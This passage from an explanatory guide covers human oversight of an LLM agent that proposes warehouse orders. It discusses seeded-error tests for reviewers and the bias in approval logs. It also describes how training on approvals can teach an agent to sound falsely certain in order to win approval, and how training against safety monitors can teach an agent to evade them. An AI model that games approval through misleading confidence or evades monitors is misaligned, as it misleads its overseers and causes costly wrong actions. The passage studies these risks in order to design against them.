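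The errors should also vary in difficulty. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026), the strongest AI systems found 57% to 73% of the subtlest errors inserted into scientific papers, while the weakest missed most errors, even obvious ones. One tool found 53.3% of numerical errors but only 8.9% of citation errors. A single average would hide such a gap, so the warehouse test should include an extra zero, a false record of goods in transit and a request with a missing email, with separate results for each.

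Reid and colleagues also suggest replaying near misses from the company's own history. An expert with plenty of time decides the right answer, and the company then checks whether reviewers reach it under their normal workload. These cases are more realistic than invented ones, but the reviewers must not remember them.

The program that places orders should keep its own list of seeded requests and never execute them, even if the manager approves them. Neither the manager nor the LLM agent should be able to read that list. The program must also keep seeded orders out of the stock database, or the policy will count them as goods in transit. The manager should learn that a request was seeded soon after answering it, both as feedback and to avoid basing a decision later in the day on false information.

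Staff should know that the company uses such tests. Hsu and colleagues call for labour protections and safeguards against using the results to punish people. They also leave open whether these tests predict how reviewers will respond to unusual cases in real operations. Someone has to think of each seeded error in advance, so the tests are least informative about exceptions that nobody expected.

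### Why approval logs give incomplete outcomes

Every approval or rejection leaves a record, and it is tempting to train the system on these records. But the company sees results only for the actions it executes. Suppose the manager approves 900 of 1,000 proposals, and 27 of them turn out to be wrong. The error rate among executed orders is 3%. If nobody knows how many of the 100 rejected proposals were wrong, the rate for all proposals could be anywhere from 2.7% to 12.7%:

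27 / 1,000 = 2.7% and (27 + 100) / 1,000 = 12.7%

If a policy learns only from executed orders, its training data leaves out the results of the proposals that the manager thought were worst. If the manager blocks every order based on a lost shipment, for example, the data may not show the damage such an order causes. The policy could then appear ready to run without the manager because the manager has kept its mistakes out of the data.

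The company can sometimes learn later whether a rejection was right. If the manager rejects an order for 1,200 units and the lost shipment then arrives, the rejection was right. The company can also investigate a random sample of rejected proposals. In medicine, it is often impossible to find out whether a rejection was right, because a patient's response to one treatment doesn't show how the same patient would have responded to another.

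Edited proposals also need separate records. If the agent proposes 1,200 units and the manager orders 900, the profit comes from the order for 900. Recording the proposal as "approved" would credit the agent with the manager's decision.

Reviewers also approve some actions without making a real decision. In the study by Salerno and colleagues, practitioners described clicking through familiar prompts and sometimes skipping the review when short of time. A model trained on those approvals would learn to treat those actions as acceptable.

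### How training on approval can reward persuasion

Suppose the company trains the LLM agent with a reward of 1 for every approval and 0 for every rejection. The agent can raise its reward by making better proposals, or by describing the same proposals in a way that gets more of them approved. In this invented example, 900 of 1,000 proposals are correct, and the agent can use either of two writing styles:

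| Writing style | Correct proposals approved | Wrong proposals approved | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| States its doubts | 828 of 900 | 40 of 100 | 0.868 |
| Sounds certain | 873 of 900 | 90 of 100 | 0.963 |

Training would favour the confident style, although that style more than doubles the number of wrong orders. At $6,000 for a wrong order and $500 for a mistaken rejection, the cautious style costs the company $276,000 and the confident style $553,500. A reward based on these costs would favour the cautious style.

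This can happen even if the agent has no intention to deceive, because training makes wording that led to approval more likely. Marusich and colleagues found overreliance even with neutral explanations, which suggests that the risk is realistic.

Results are therefore a better basis for training than approvals, although they arrive late and are missing for rejected proposals. When the company uses the manager's answers, it should include the stated reasons, since the manager could have rejected a proposal because the quantity was wrong or just because they were busy.

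Reid and colleagues advise keeping the scores from safety monitors out of any reward, because training against a monitor can teach an agent to evade it. The same reasoning applies to seeded-error results and review times. An agent rewarded for quick reviews, for instance, might learn to leave out the doubts that make reviewers stop and think.

Training on these logs also produces a new system, and the old test results may not apply to it. Hsu and colleagues would withdraw an assessment after a change to the model or its surrounding software that could alter the behaviour tested. After retraining the warehouse agent, the company would have to repeat at least the replay, the fault tests and the reviewer trial, because a change in how the agent writes can affect which errors the manager catches even when the proposed quantities stay the same.
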